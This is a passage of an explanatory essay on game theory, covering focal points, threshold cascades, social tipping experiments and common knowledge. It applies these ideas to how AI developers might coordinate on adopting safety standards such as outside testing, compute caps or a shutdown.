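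Companies can talk to each other, unlike the couple in the store, but Schelling thought focal points still matter in open negotiation. Usually both sides would accept any of a range of deals rather than have none. Within that range, each side could hold out for a little more, and each knows that the other would give way rather than lose the deal. The talks end at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat, which may be a round number or an earlier settlement. A negotiator who drops from a demand of 60 percent to 50 can stop there, whereas one who drops to 49 looks ready to keep conceding. The member states of UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, argued at length over funding formulas before settling on 1 percent of gross national product.

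### How precedent renews itself

The philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people keep coordinating after they first succeed. His best-known example comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties called back, they got busy signals, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents came to expect the original caller to call back, though the opposite rule would have worked equally well.

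In Lewis's account, a convention is a regular way of acting in a recurring coordination problem. Nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do, and all of this is common knowledge. Precedent keeps the convention going. People remember that when a call was cut off in the past, the original caller called back, so they expect the same next time. Each person then does best by acting on that expectation, which sets another precedent.

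A practice can start without a good reason, from a lucky guess or an outsider's suggestion, and then sustain itself because each instance leads people to expect the next. Bad practices sustain themselves just as well. Every model that a company releases without an outside test adds to the expectation that the next company will skip the test too. Precedents can also be ambiguous, since a new case resembles several old ones in different ways, and people can follow a precedent together only if they see the same resemblance.

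### Why salience works

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested these questions in the laboratory in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). Some participants could give any answer they liked, while others were rewarded for matching an unseen partner. Asked for a day of the year, about 6 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second wrote December 25. Asked for a positive number, the first group most often wrote 7, at 11 percent, while 40 percent of the second group wrote 1. People who want to match do more than write whatever comes to mind or guess what comes to other people's minds, because guessing would have led them to 7.

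Economists have two main explanations for how focal points settle which equilibrium is played. The first is level-k reasoning, also known as cognitive hierarchy theory, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to her. A level-1 player predicts what a level-0 player would pick and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player replies to level 1, and so on. In this account, an option becomes focal because it appeals to level-0 players, or because others believe it does.

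In team reasoning, each player asks which rule would serve both of them best if both followed it. "Choose the smallest number" is a better rule than "choose your favorite number" because it gives both players the same answer.

Team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory disagree when the odd one out is not the favorite. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments and found strong support for team reasoning in one and for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other. Dutch participants saw the list Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, in which only Mannheim is not a capital. Seventeen percent said Mannheim when guessing what someone else had picked, compared with 44 percent when trying to coordinate. English participants, who saw Calais alongside four capitals, mostly ignored Calais and coordinated on Paris, which was also the most common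 guess.

Famous alternatives can distract people from an option that would help them coordinate. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) asked students to try to choose the same name from a list of three. When the list was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced the two obscure presidents, only 22 percent did, and the students matched about as often as if they had chosen at random. Yet 80 percent picked Tianjin when asked which item didn't belong, so they could see that it was different but didn't use the difference to coordinate. A safety standard that is the only one of its kind may likewise attract few adopters if several well-known companies each have a prominent policy.

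Language models can also coordinate on focal points, though they don't always find the same things obvious as people do. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main analysis, which covered models that anyone can download, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where shared culture mattered more. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option listed, even though the order was random. The models coordinated as well as people or better when Aharon and colleagues asked them for the option most culturally relevant to humans. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, so companies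 whose AI agents deal with one another can't assume that the agents will converge.

### When each side prefers a different answer

In the examples so far, the players mostly did not care which option they coordinated on. Companies usually do care, and each may want the industry's common safety test to look like the one it already runs. Schelling believed that the need to agree would override such preferences. In one version of his coin problem, player A got $3 and B got $2 if both said heads, and the prizes were reversed for tails. Heads was still the most common choice, picked by 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's. But a randomly paired A and B would have matched only about 58 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for two players when the prizes were equal.

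*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports from controlled experiments that obvious labels lose much of their power once the players' payoffs differ even slightly. In one game, two students from the same class each chose X or Y without communicating, and both won money if they matched. When a match paid each player $5, 76 percent chose X, so a random pair would match 64 percent of the time. When it paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, with X better for one and Y better for the other, the matching rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent they would have reached by tossing coins. With $5 and $6, it was 46 percent.

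Level-k reasoning can explain how people do worse than chance. Suppose that level-0 players choose their own favorite 52 percent of the time (an invented figure) and that both players are at level 1. With $5 and $5.10 at stake, giving way to the partner is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 and insisting on one's own favorite is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so both players give way and fail to coordinate. With $6 in place of $5.10, insisting is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so both insist and again fail to coordinate. Most students likewise gave way when the difference was 10 cents and insisted when it was a dollar. Team reasoning explains these results poorly, because both players would still benefit from following the rule "both choose X."

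A more conspicuous focal point restores some of the lost coordination. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022), 210 participants saw pies with one red slice and the rest white. Each slice displayed how much money each of two players would win if both chose it. Adding white slices made the red one stand out more. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen players would choose the same slice.

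| Payoffs | Two slices | Eleven slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each on every slice | 58% | 85% |
| Red pays 10.1 and 10, one white slice pays 10 and 10.1 | 50% | 61% |
| Red pays 15 and 6, one white slice pays 6 and 15 | 49% | 57% |
| Red pays 10 each, one white slice pays 11 each | 93% | 59% |

In the second and third games, the other white slices paid the same as red. With eleven slices, conflict still hurt coordination, but players coordinated better than with two. Neither level-k reasoning nor team reasoning predicts this improvement without further assumptions, because red was already the obvious slice on the smaller pies.

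In the last row, both players preferred the same white slice, but a more conspicuous red slice drew some players away from it. The same could happen to AI developers if a weak standard gets so much publicity that it competes with a better one they would otherwise have agreed on.

Experience with easy cases also seems to help. When Rojo Arjona and colleagues had another 98 people play with all four sizes of pie, 85 percent chose red in the mildest conflict on a two-slice pie, compared with 54 percent of people who saw only that pie. The researchers suggest that players learned to use the red slice where it was most obvious and carried the habit over. Developers might similarly benefit from starting with a small matter on which they hardly disagree, such as a common format for reporting incidents.

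The same paper reviews earlier attempts to repair coordination, which had mixed success. In a bargaining game by Isoni and colleagues (2013), players claimed valuable discs on a table and earned money only if no disc had two claimants. Conflict did less harm there than in the games of Crawford and colleagues. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) changed the size of the payoffs, but players still had trouble coordinating. Penczynski and colleagues (2021) made the players' shared payoff more visible, which improved coordination but did not undo the damage.

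In all these games, players who fail to match get nothing, whereas a developer that adopts a standard alone takes a loss. In the two-firm example, a developer had to be at least 60 percent sure that its rival would adopt the standard too. About 72 percent of players chose red in the strongest conflict on the eleven-slice pie, compared with 54 percent on the two-slice pie, so only the more conspicuous focal point would have met that threshold. People who stood to lose money might also have chosen red less often. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which standard firms will choose than about whether they will leave an equilibrium that has no standard.

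Companies can discuss their differences before choosing, which most of the students could not, but who speaks first may matter a great deal. In Schelling's letter game, one player proposed R, the letter that suited that player best, before the organizer cut off communication. Thirteen of 17 people then chose R, including eight of the nine who had received the proposal. The first company or institute to publish a complete testing standard may gain a similar advantage, even if its rivals would have preferred another standard, unless they publish theirs at the same time.

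### Law as a focal point

An outsider with no stake and no power can also supply the focal point. In another of Schelling's games, one player had lost $16 and the other had found it, and they would forfeit the money if their claims added up to more than $16. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then left. All 15 people who played wrote down exactly the amount suggested for their role.

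The legal scholar Richard McAdams argued in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) that law sometimes works like this mediator. People may obey a law because they fear punishment or respect the authority behind it, but also because they can predict from it what everyone else will do. At an intersection where the traffic light has failed, drivers will often follow the hand signals of a bystander with no authority. Each driver would like to go first, but a driver who sees the bystander wave the other car through expects it to move, and waits. Schelling had suggested something similar about the authority of a constitution in times of anarchy, and about an old gang leader whom people obey because they expect others to help punish anyone who doesn't.

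McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the theory in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005) with a game much like the intersection, in which each player wants the other to yield but both do badly if neither does. A message that pointed to one of the two equilibria made people more likely to play it, even when a spinner selected the message and everyone knew nothing enforced it. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), they gave participants written accounts of disputes and found that the legal rule influenced judgments about whether to comply, even with sanctions and legitimacy held constant.

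A law with weak penalties could therefore have a large effect on AI developers if their game has more than one equilibrium. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, developers facing a fine of 2 still needed a reason to expect one another to adopt the standard, and the law that imposes the fine might give them that reason. Without the fine, the law's focal effect would not be enough to keep them to the standard.

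A law can also serve as a focal point only if everyone knows it and reads it the same way, which depends partly on public announcements and common knowledge. If two governments require different tests, each test may be the obvious choice in its own country, but neither may be obvious for the industry as a whole. An established practice can also be a stronger focal point than a new statute, as when most drivers ignore a speed limit. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how much people comply with a law because it is a focal point and how much because they fear penalties.

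### What makes a rule focal

A rule is more likely to become focal if it has one obvious value and few terms to adjust, if it follows a precedent, and if the parties can see whether others are keeping it. Schelling's main example is poison gas, which neither side used in the Second World War. The two sides might have agreed to allow "some gas", for instance only against soldiers or only by defending forces. Some of these limits might have been fairer, but each would have raised questions about how much gas was allowed, where and in what circumstances. "No gas" left nothing to specify, so each side could arrive at it by guessing what the other would accept.

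Extra terms make coordination harder even when each is reasonable. Schelling asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without communicating. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split. The new information gave them more grounds for a fair division and made it harder to guess which one the other person would use. A safety standard with separate allowances for company size, type of model and intended use may be fairer than a flat rule but have the same problem.

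A rule also works better if violating it differs in kind from complying with it. The line between atomic and conventional weapons held in the Korean War, and Schelling doubted that a limit on the size of atomic weapons could have held. The United States likewise gave the French in Indochina equipment but no troops. It could show that it was sending no troops far more easily than that it would send only a few. "No release without an outside test" has this advantage over "adequate testing before release", because a rival can check whether a test took place without having to judge how good it was. But the simpler rule may demand too little, since a superficial test would satisfy it.

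### Shutdowns and compute caps

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an essay on an internet forum, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that "shut it all down" is a focal policy and that a cap on the computing power used for training is not. The slogan stands for a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, that governments jointly halt research on smarter-than-human AI. People can still work out what a simple policy was even if it gets garbled as it spreads. A cap needs a number, and nothing explains why it should be that number rather than one ten times larger. Companies can lobby over the number, as they can over the conditions in "shut it all down if we see evidence of deception".

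Schelling argued that "no gas" is easier to coordinate on than a limit on how much gas to use, and this holds when the limit is a newly invented number. But numbers can become focal too. When Schelling asked 41 people to name the same amount of money, 38 wrote a power of ten, and the most popular answer, $1,000,000, got 12 votes. Roundness therefore narrows the choice without settling it, and precedent or law can then single out one number. This gives the compute thresholds already in some laws an advantage over any new figure.

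A shutdown is also harder to define than its slogan suggests. Nobody can observe directly whether a line of research will lead to smarter-than-human systems, so governments would have to decide which projects to stop. They might well decide by the amount of computing power, in which case the shutdown would need a numerical threshold too. Its advantage would then lie mainly in persuading the public and getting governments to negotiate, and less in defining what a laboratory may do on a given day.

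A more basic objection is that a rule must be acceptable to those it binds. The forum essay concedes that people who would lose money, status or careers in a shutdown will probably converge on another policy. It suggests letting a single organization do all AGI research, and describes "We must beat China" as a rival focal point. Because several slogans are well known, none is unique in the way "no gas" was.

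Schelling accepted that a focal rule may treat one side unfairly, but only within the range of deals that each side prefers to no deal. Suppose a developer values no agreement at 0, a compute cap at 3 and a shutdown at −2. It might accept a cap that it finds too low, but it will reject a shutdown, however prominent. If it comes to believe that an unrestrained race is likely to end in catastrophe, and so values no agreement at −5, both proposals fall within the range and the simplicity of a shutdown starts to count in its favor. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two policies is therefore about how dangerous the race is. Someone who thinks the companies will continue to regard a shutdown as worse than racing has reason to try to make one particular cap focal, even though that is harder than promoting a simple slogan.

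## How early adopters can tip the rest

Even when one standard stands out, somebody has to adopt it first. Companies rarely all move at once, and each can see what others have done before it decides. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of sequential decision. His main example is a riot, which is more dangerous for the first few people who join than for later ones, because the police are less likely to catch any one person in a large crowd. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group he would have to see join before the benefits of joining began to outweigh the drawbacks for him, and he joined too. Instigators have a threshold of zero and will riot even if nobody else does.

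### Ten developers who wait for one another

In the model, each developer has a threshold, which is the number of others that must adopt before it will. In each round, every remaining developer whose threshold has been met by the adopters so far also adopts. The process ends when a round adds nobody.

Suppose ten developers will each adopt once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The developer with a threshold of 0 adopts first, which prompts the developer with a threshold of 1, and after ten rounds all ten have adopted. This is a threshold cascade, in which each adoption meets the next developer's threshold.

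If the second developer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first developer still adopts, but no other developer is willing to follow just one adopter, so adoption stops there. In Granovetter's version with 100 people, the same change reduces a riot of 100 to one person breaking a window. He imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

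A very small difference in burden could have this effect. In the running example, a developer's payoff from adopting is 10x − 6, where x is the share of the others that adopt and 6 is the burden of the standard. With nine others, each adopter adds 10/9, or about 1.11, to that payoff. If the burden varies between developers, one with a burden of 1.1 needs one other adopter to gain from adopting, and one with a burden of 1.2 needs two. Raising one company's burden from 1.1 to 1.2 could therefore leave the industry with one adopter instead of ten.

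The table shows how many developers are willing to adopt once a given number have done so. The last column is for ten identical developers that each wait for six others.

| Adopters so far | Thresholds 0 to 9 | Second threshold raised to 2 | All thresholds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On a graph of this process, the horizontal axis shows the number of adopters so far, and the vertical axis shows the number of developers willing to adopt. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. Where the curve of willing developers lies above the diagonal, more developers are willing to adopt than have done so, and adoption grows. It stops where the curve first meets the diagonal. With thresholds of 0 to 9, that happens at ten adopters. With the altered threshold, the curve touches the diagonal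 at one adopter, so adoption stops there, even though the curve rises above the diagonal again at two. Granovetter wrote the rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are at or below r.

The average threshold is a poor guide to how many people eventually join. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose gradually to around six as the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100 just beyond that point.

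Chance matters too, especially in a small group. Suppose that each of ten developers is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 9, independently of the others. There is a 35 percent chance that none of them has a threshold of zero, in which case nobody starts. In another 13 percent of cases, a single developer starts and no one follows. All ten adopt only about 24 percent of the time. Two industries whose companies have similar attitudes could therefore end up with opposite outcomes, so a standard's failure does not show that most companies opposed it.

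### Whose adoption counts most

When all ten developers are identical, no cascade starts by itself. With a tipping share of 0.6, a developer gains by adopting only if at least six of its nine rivals adopt (0.6 × 9 = 5.4, rounded up). Six committed adopters, companies that adopt and stay whatever the others do, are therefore enough to tip the other four. If the six move together, each loses only about 0.44 until the others join and then earns 4.

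In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther (2010) use the term "tipping set" for a group whose adoption leads everyone else to adopt. They began with airline security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, where an airline gains more from its own precautions when other airlines take precautions too. They proved that if each adopter makes adopting more attractive to everyone else by at least some fixed amount, and there are enough players, there is a tipping set smaller than the whole industry.

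The best company to move first may be the most reluctant one. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, each of ten players earns the number of others who adopt if it adopts too, while player i earns 0.91 × i by staying out. Player 1 therefore waits for one other player to adopt, player 2 waits for two, and so on, so nobody starts. If player 5 adopts unconditionally, players 1 to 4 follow, but player 6 needs six others and sees only five. If player 10 adopts unconditionally, all the others follow. Player 10 makes the difference because the others could never have induced it to adopt, whereas a more eager player would have joined soon after they did. But player 10 is also the hardest to persuade. Even if everyone else adopts, it earns 9 from adopting and 9.1 from staying out, so somebody would have to compensate it for the difference.

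The size of early adopters also affects whether they can tip the rest. Suppose that two leading developers each account for 30 percent of the industry and eight smaller ones for 5 percent each, and that x now measures the adopters' share of the industry outside the developer that is deciding. If both leaders adopt, x for a small developer is 60/95, or 0.63, which is above the tipping share of 0.6, so all eight join. If only the eight small developers adopt, x for each leader is 40/70, or 0.57, so both leaders stay out.

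Companies may also pay more attention to some rivals than to others. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd of 100 people, 48 of whom are rioting. If he weighs everyone equally, he doesn't join. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend double, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Such ties can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, the most common result was that only one person rioted.

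Some companies may never adopt. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model* therefore separates certain and potential actors from the rest of the population, and its model can settle at partial adoption. How much harm a permanent holdout does depends on its threshold. If ten developers have thresholds of 0 through 9, one each, nine still adopt when the developer with the highest threshold refuses, but only three do when the developer waiting for three others refuses.

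### Neighborhoods and revolutions

Granovetter adapted the idea of thresholds from Schelling. In Schelling's models of segregation, a white resident leaves a neighborhood once the nonwhite share passes some level, and each departure raises that share for those who remain. Heal and Kunreuther cite David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein, who found strong evidence of such tipping in American cities between 1970 and 2000. Schelling later applied the same reasoning to jaywalking, applause and attendance at faculty seminars. His main finding, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, was that one set of preferences can have several equilibria, so a seminar can be full or dying with the same people on the mailing list.

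These models take thresholds as given, but people often hide them. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran tried to explain why revolutions surprise even those with the most at stake. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

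Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, or publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. In his model, each person weighs the discomfort of misrepresenting his own view against the rewards and punishments for taking a public side, which depend on how many others take it. Someone who hates the regime may support it in public as long as the opposition looks weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger leads a few people to oppose the regime openly, which makes it safer for others to do the same. Afterward, people reveal grievances they had hidden, and the revolution seems to have been inevitable.

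AI companies could be hiding their preferences in a similar way. A developer that would welcome mandatory testing may say it would cripple the industry, to avoid alarming investors or breaking with its trade association. Its rivals would then underestimate how many companies are ready to adopt testing. But Kuran's theory gives no way to tell sincere public opposition from feigned opposition before the change comes. It also assumes that each person has too little influence to affect the outcome, which isn't true of a company with a third of the market.

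### Following others because they may know something

A company might also adopt a standard because it thinks the earlier adopters had good reasons. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called a chain of such copying an informational cascade. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model of herding that year. Heal and Kunreuther explain that people in his model assume, sometimes wrongly, that others' choices rest on private information.

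Suppose that developers decide one after another whether to adopt a new test for dangerous capabilities, and that the test is worth adopting only if it works, regardless of how many others use it. Each developer runs a private trial that is right 70 percent of the time. Each can see what earlier developers decided but not their trial results, and follows its own trial when the evidence is evenly split. If the first two adopt, the third can infer that both had favorable results. Even if its own result is unfavorable, the favorable results outnumber it two to one, so the third adopts. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted either way, so it learns nothing from that decision. The fourth and everyone after it adopt for the same reason as the third, so the tenth developer has no better evidence than the third did.

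When the test is useless, the first two trials both mislead 9 percent of the time. If the first two developers disagree, the process starts again with the next two. A long line of developers ends up adopting the useless test in about 16 percent of cases. But the error is easy to correct because so little evidence supports it. If one developer publishes an unfavorable result, the next developer to get an unfavorable result has equal evidence on both sides and follows its own result.

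A threshold cascade is less vulnerable to news that an early adopter made a mistake. A developer that adopted because six others had still has reason to stay as long as those six do, even after learning that the first of them was wrong to join. Real adoptions can combine learning from others with wanting to match them. A smaller company that copies a leading lab's safety tests may believe that the lab knows which tests work, want to match what customers now expect, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from its announcement.

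### Committed minorities in the laboratory

Experiments can partly answer how many committed adopters it takes to tip a group. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of a face and each partner typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name. Centola and colleagues then introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name.

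In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25 to 31 percent, a majority switched every time. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

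A quarter of the group is enough to tip the rest, even though a person gains by switching only if at least half of his partners use the new name, because random pairing leads some people to meet the new name unusually often. Centola and colleagues' model, in which people choose the best reply to roughly their last 12 encounters, predicted about 80 percent of individual choices. With 25 percent confederates, a person meets the new name three times in 12 on average, but six or more times in about 5 percent of such runs. With 15 percent confederates, the chance of six or more is only 0.5 percent. The few who switch after an unusual run expose others to the new name, and if there are enough of them, the change keeps spreading.

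Centola and colleagues warned that 25 percent is not a universal threshold, and other estimates support this. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports values from 3.5 to 40 percent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20 to 30 percent as typical but cites a survey of the field that found the threshold depends on how people are connected and how they think. Campaigners have been less careful. The essay *Social tipping points are probably overrated* criticizes the environmental writer George Monbiot for putting the threshold for changing society at roughly 25 percent of the population.

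The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on the convention itself. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a language model play a similar naming game, with letters of the alphabet as names. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter had to be displaced. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had settled on the weaker of two letters switched to the other without any committed agents. These are older models, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

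*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (Ye, Zino and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with groups closer to the size of an industry. Each of the 20 groups had 12 players, including two to four bots that first helped establish one option and then kept choosing the other. Everyone could see how their group had split in the previous round. Sixteen groups switched completely, and in 15 of those the change was sudden once it began, regardless of the number of bots. People tended to repeat their last choice but also to follow a visible trend, which would explain a long delay followed by a rapid change.

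However, the payment rule probably made switching easier. Ye and colleagues paid a group prize only if everybody chose the same option, and since the bots never changed their choice, the players could win only by matching it. A developer that rejects a standard, by contrast, can still earn money.

### When groups fail to tip

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tested whether groups would abandon a norm once change became desirable. They assigned 1,020 students to 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, randomly matched pairs chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then, one by one, the members' payoffs changed to favor green, until the whole group would have been better off switching. Everyone knew about these changes. Two players who chose different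 colors each paid a penalty, which was larger for the player whose color was less popular in the group, so the first to switch faced the largest penalties.

If b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred color and p is the maximum penalty, the tipping share in this game is

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

For example, when b is 40 percent of p, a player does better by switching once 30 percent of the group has switched. People who believe their own example will speed up the change are willing to start earlier. With plausible assumptions about such beliefs, the model predicted that groups would almost always change when the tipping share was below 35 percent, and that the chance of change would fall quickly to zero above that level. Each condition had six groups.

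| Condition | Tipping share | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | about 40% | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll during the game | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for those who changed first | 43% | 3 of 6 |
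| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows and in all of Centola and colleagues' groups. The most discouraging result is in the fourth row, where members who could lower the penalty for nonconformity raised it instead, partly to avoid a messy transition. This left them stuck with a norm that hardly anyone wanted.

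Neither the poll nor the information altered the payoffs, yet nine of the twelve groups that received one or the other changed. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary of the work, gives the figure as ten. Hidden preferences can't fully explain why the baseline groups didn't change, because those groups knew how preferences were shifting. The poll provided an occasion when everyone in a group could see that the others wanted to change too. Faster news had no such effect. In most groups, it reduced the number of attempts to change, apparently because would-be leaders found out sooner that nobody was following them.

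The smaller groups, which had ten members each judging by the totals, are closest in size to the AI industry. Half of them abandoned the old norm, compared with none of the larger baseline groups, though with only six groups in each condition the difference could be due to chance. The smaller groups also had the lowest average earnings of any condition, because their transitions took so long. In all conditions, most of the people who led the change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. The prize for changing first produced leaders in every group, but often too few people were willing to follow them.

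### From crowds to a handful of companies

The 25 percent figure does not apply to AI developers. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, a small minority could win because random pairing made some people meet its members unusually often. Developers can all read the same announcements, so no company is likely to mistake two adopters out of ten for a majority. In the running example, the committed group has to be six of the ten companies, although two may be enough if they are large.

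Commitment is also harder to get from companies than from the experiments' confederates and bots, who lost nothing by persisting. A company that adopts a costly standard has to justify the expense to its owners for as long as its rivals hold back. The experiments also didn't reward people for holding out after the others had changed, whereas the earlier payoff of t·x does. With ten developers, that payoff raises the number of committed developers needed from six to seven at t = 2 and to eight at t = 3.

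Having few developers helps in one respect, because one of ten companies can expect its own decision to influence the others, whereas Granovetter's rioters respond only to those who have already joined. Suppose the ten identical developers decide publicly, in a fixed order, and can't change their decisions later. The last will adopt if at least six others have. Knowing this, the ninth will adopt if at least five have, since its own adoption makes six and brings in the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, so the first adopts because it expects all the others to follow, and the industry needs no instigator or committed group.

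Real developers don't decide in a fixed order, and each would rather adopt late than bear the disadvantages of being early, just as each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model would rather be the second to stop. The first developer must also trust nine others to reason as it does. Still, early adopters can have more influence when the others look ahead. Two adopters in a threshold cascade count only as two of the six that the others are waiting for, but in an expectation cascade they may persuade the other eight that at least six will eventually adopt, and all eight can then join at once. A prominent refusal can likewise discourage developers that were about to adopt.

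## How public signals change what everyone expects

An announcement can start an expectation cascade only if each company knows that the others have heard it. Otherwise each may still hold back, like the two firms in the earlier example that had heard of each other's willingness only in private. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a long exchange of messages between such firms may not clear up their doubts.

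### The electronic mail game

In a version of the game with the running example's payoffs, a new safety test has a 50 percent chance of working, and firm A learns whether it does. If the test is useless, a firm that adopts it loses 6 whatever the other does. If it works, the firms get 4 each when both adopt, and a lone adopter loses 6. Whenever the test works, A's computer automatically sends firm B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. The computers send 100 messages on average, so both firms usually know that the test works, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels.

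Yet neither firm adopts, however many messages get through. If B hears nothing, the test is almost certainly useless, so B stays out. Now suppose A has sent its first message and received no reply. Either A's message got lost or B's reply did. A's message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at 50.3 percent, because B's computer replies only if A's message arrives. A therefore sees at most a 49.7 percent chance that B will adopt. It needs 60 percent, so it stays out. If B's first reply gets no answer, B concludes by the same reasoning that A probably never received it and is staying out, so B stays out too. The same argument applies to every further message.

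The result depends on the burden of the standard. If that burden were 4 instead of 6, a 49.7 percent chance would be enough for A, and both firms could adopt once the first message arrived.

Coordination also depends on who informs whom. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can then coordinate if messages rarely fail. Suppose a standards body emails both firms whenever the test works. A firm that gets the email is 99 percent sure the other got one too, so it adopts the test. This would work even if each email had nearly a 40 percent chance of getting lost. Meetings help less when some players are absent. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's result can survive among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A series of meetings among some of the AI companies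 may therefore achieve less than one meeting of all of them.

### Ceremonies, advertisements and open letters

People get around the problem with public events. Chwe (1998), in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, argued that mass ceremonies help sustain power because they create common knowledge, and that people coordinate better when they talk in a circle facing inward. Everyone watching a presidential inauguration knows that everyone else is seeing it too, as Postrel explains in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, even though few of them learn anything new about who is president. An open letter can work the same way. "Pacing the Frontier", which AI company employees signed in July 2026, can be read as an attempt to create common knowledge.

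Some evidence suggests that publicity matters apart from content. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?*, Chwe describes a soap opera that influenced villagers when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings, but apparently not otherwise. He also studied television advertising, where a Super Bowl spot costs more per viewer than one with a smaller audience. He found that companies paying this premium tend to sell products that people want partly because others buy them, such as computers and beer, rather than products like batteries.

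Nobody can think through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people infer such beliefs from an event being public. Participants who read about two characters witnessing something together, such as a car crash, were 88 percent confident that the characters knew about the event and 73 percent confident in beliefs nested six deep. Asked indirectly about beliefs of any depth, 63 percent thought them justified after a public event, compared with 23 percent when one character had secretly learned of the other's knowledge. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which people were more willing to hunt stag after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages.

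### A cost that nobody knows exactly

So far, every developer has known exactly how burdensome the standard is. In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They called these global games. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out the theory for many players and applies it to bank runs and currency crises.

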